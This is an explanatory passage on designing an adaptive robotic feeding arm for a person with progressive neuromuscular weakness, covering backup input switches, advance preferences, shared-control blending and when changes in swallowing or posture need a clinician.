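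The replacement shouldn't depend on muscles that are likely to weaken at the same time. Speech may be a poor backup for Ruth's head switch. *The clinical assessment of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis patients' prognosis* found that weak neck muscles were more common with bulbar onset, which also affects speech and swallowing. Eye tracking may also become difficult for some people. In one interview study covered by *What is known about muscle weakness, balance impairments and indoor mobility limitations*, 76% of people with oculopharyngeal muscular dystrophy, which affects the eyelids and throat, reported weak eye muscles or drooping eyelids. A finger or foot switch might remain usable for longer for some people.

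Ruth could use both devices for a few weeks, with the old switch confirming or canceling what the new one detects. That would give the system labeled examples of her errors on the new device. The system shouldn't estimate her long-term error rates from the first sessions, because she will improve with practice. Even the simple pegboard test takes three or four tries to give a reliable baseline.

A brain-computer interface may help when movement is nearly gone, but it can also fail. In 2024, researchers in Utrecht described a woman with advanced ALS who used an implanted interface to communicate at home for seven years. She used it more as her eye tracker became unreliable. After about six years she began using it less, and she stopped when it no longer responded reliably. The researchers found no technical fault, but her brain signals had weakened, probably because of the disease. This is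 a single case, and she was controlling a communication device, not a robot arm.

Evidence from feeding arms covers much shorter periods. The FEAST and Washington home tests lasted five days. *Usability and Functional Outcomes of the Obi3 Robotic Feeding Device* (Fairman, 2026) reports a one-week trial in which 15 people with severe arm impairments became much more able to feed themselves, according to the manufacturer's unvalidated scale. The manufacturer also ran the study, and Fairman calls for longer ones. One FEAST participant had used a simpler mechanical feeder for more than 20 years, so people may well keep a feeding arm long enough for their abilities to change. None of these trials tested whether a learning arm can adapt to such changes.

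### Recording preferences in advance

While Ruth can still explain herself easily, she can record what the arm should do if she loses an ability. Her instructions might include:

- If I can't turn left, come from the front, not the right.
- If I get tired, slow down before you skip a question.
- If I can't answer, ask my husband what I would want, not what is quickest.

Short videos would make this more precise. Ruth could watch the arm approach a mannequin in several ways and say which she would accept if she could no longer turn her head. Her carer and therapist could then use her answers instead of guessing when her signals become hard to read.

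But she can't know exactly how she will feel once her body has changed. Someone who now dislikes the idea of having food placed in her mouth may later prefer it to a sore neck. The arm should therefore use an old instruction as a starting point and tell her when it is doing so. A current refusal always overrides the old instruction, even if the signal is unclear. She should review the list every few months while that is easy for her. Otherwise, like the outdated notes in the PAHF experiments, the plan could stop a carer from asking what she wants now.

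### More help than the user wants

An arm that takes over too much can remove control that Ruth still has. FEAST participants disagreed about how much they wanted to hand over, and Nejati Javaremi and Argall cite a study in which wheelchair users with spinal cord injuries wanted to keep as much control as possible. The risk is easy to see in systems that blend a person's command with the robot's. Farhadi and colleagues give a common formula:

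u = (1 − α) · u_person + α · u_robot

where *u* is the resulting movement and α is the robot's share of control. Suppose someone with muscular dystrophy pushes a joystick left at 10 centimeters a second while the robot plans to move right at the same speed. With α = 0.8, the arm moves right at 6 centimeters a second. If the system raises α whenever the person's commands weaken, they will lose more and more disagreements because of their weakness. A better rule would give the robot more control over steadying the spoon but leave the direction to the user.

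Users can keep control even when the robot does more of the movement automatically. Both people who tried FEAST at home felt that it gave them more control over their meals than their professional caregivers did. Ruth can let the arm do all the moving and still decide what she eats, when, and how fast.

The worry about practice is harder to settle. If the arm always comes to the middle, Ruth may stop turning her head and lose some movement sooner. But dinner is a poor time for exercise if the effort leaves her too tired to finish eating. She could practice at another time, with advice from a therapist. *Use and subjective experience of the impact of motor-assisted movement exercisers* surveyed 144 people with ALS who had used exercise machines for an average of eight months. The survey shows that people with quite advanced disease can exercise separately from daily tasks, but it doesn't show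 that the exercise slowed their decline.

Ruth should also be able to choose what to put her effort into. She might turn her head herself at breakfast, then let the arm come closer at dinner so that she has the energy to talk.

### Changes that need a clinician

Fairman separates self-feeding, which means bringing food to the mouth, from eating and swallowing. That is also a sensible limit on what a robot arm learns. The arm can learn where to hold the spoon, but it shouldn't infer from Ruth accepting a bite that she can swallow it safely.

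Suppose Ruth starts refusing water because thin liquids make her cough. A system that treats this as a preference might offer water less often, leaving her dehydrated while her swallowing gets worse. If it learned to give her smaller sips, the coughing might become less obvious, which would delay an assessment. Coughing, a wet-sounding voice, food left in the mouth, much slower meals or unexplained weight loss should prompt a call to a clinician who assesses swallowing. The clinician and Ruth should decide together on food texture, drink thickness, portion size and head position.

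A user whose head has started to drop also needs an assessment. Head drop can make swallowing and breathing harder, according to *An Objective Functional Characterisation of Head Movement Impairment*, so lowering the spoon to follow the head may be dangerous. It may also be partly treatable. *The Short and Intensive Rehabilitation (SHAiR) Program Improves Dropped Head Syndrome* describes a 75-year-old man with ALS whose head drop and neck pain improved during two weeks of rehabilitation. A single case can't show that the program would help others, but a robot arm that adjusted to his posture without alerting anyone might have delayed his treatment.

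New trouble with breathing, sudden weakness and new pain also need medical attention. While Ruth waits to be seen, the arm may slow down, leave more time between bites or stop, but it shouldn't save those changes as her preferences. If she is coughing or struggling to breathe, it should back away and call for someone immediately.
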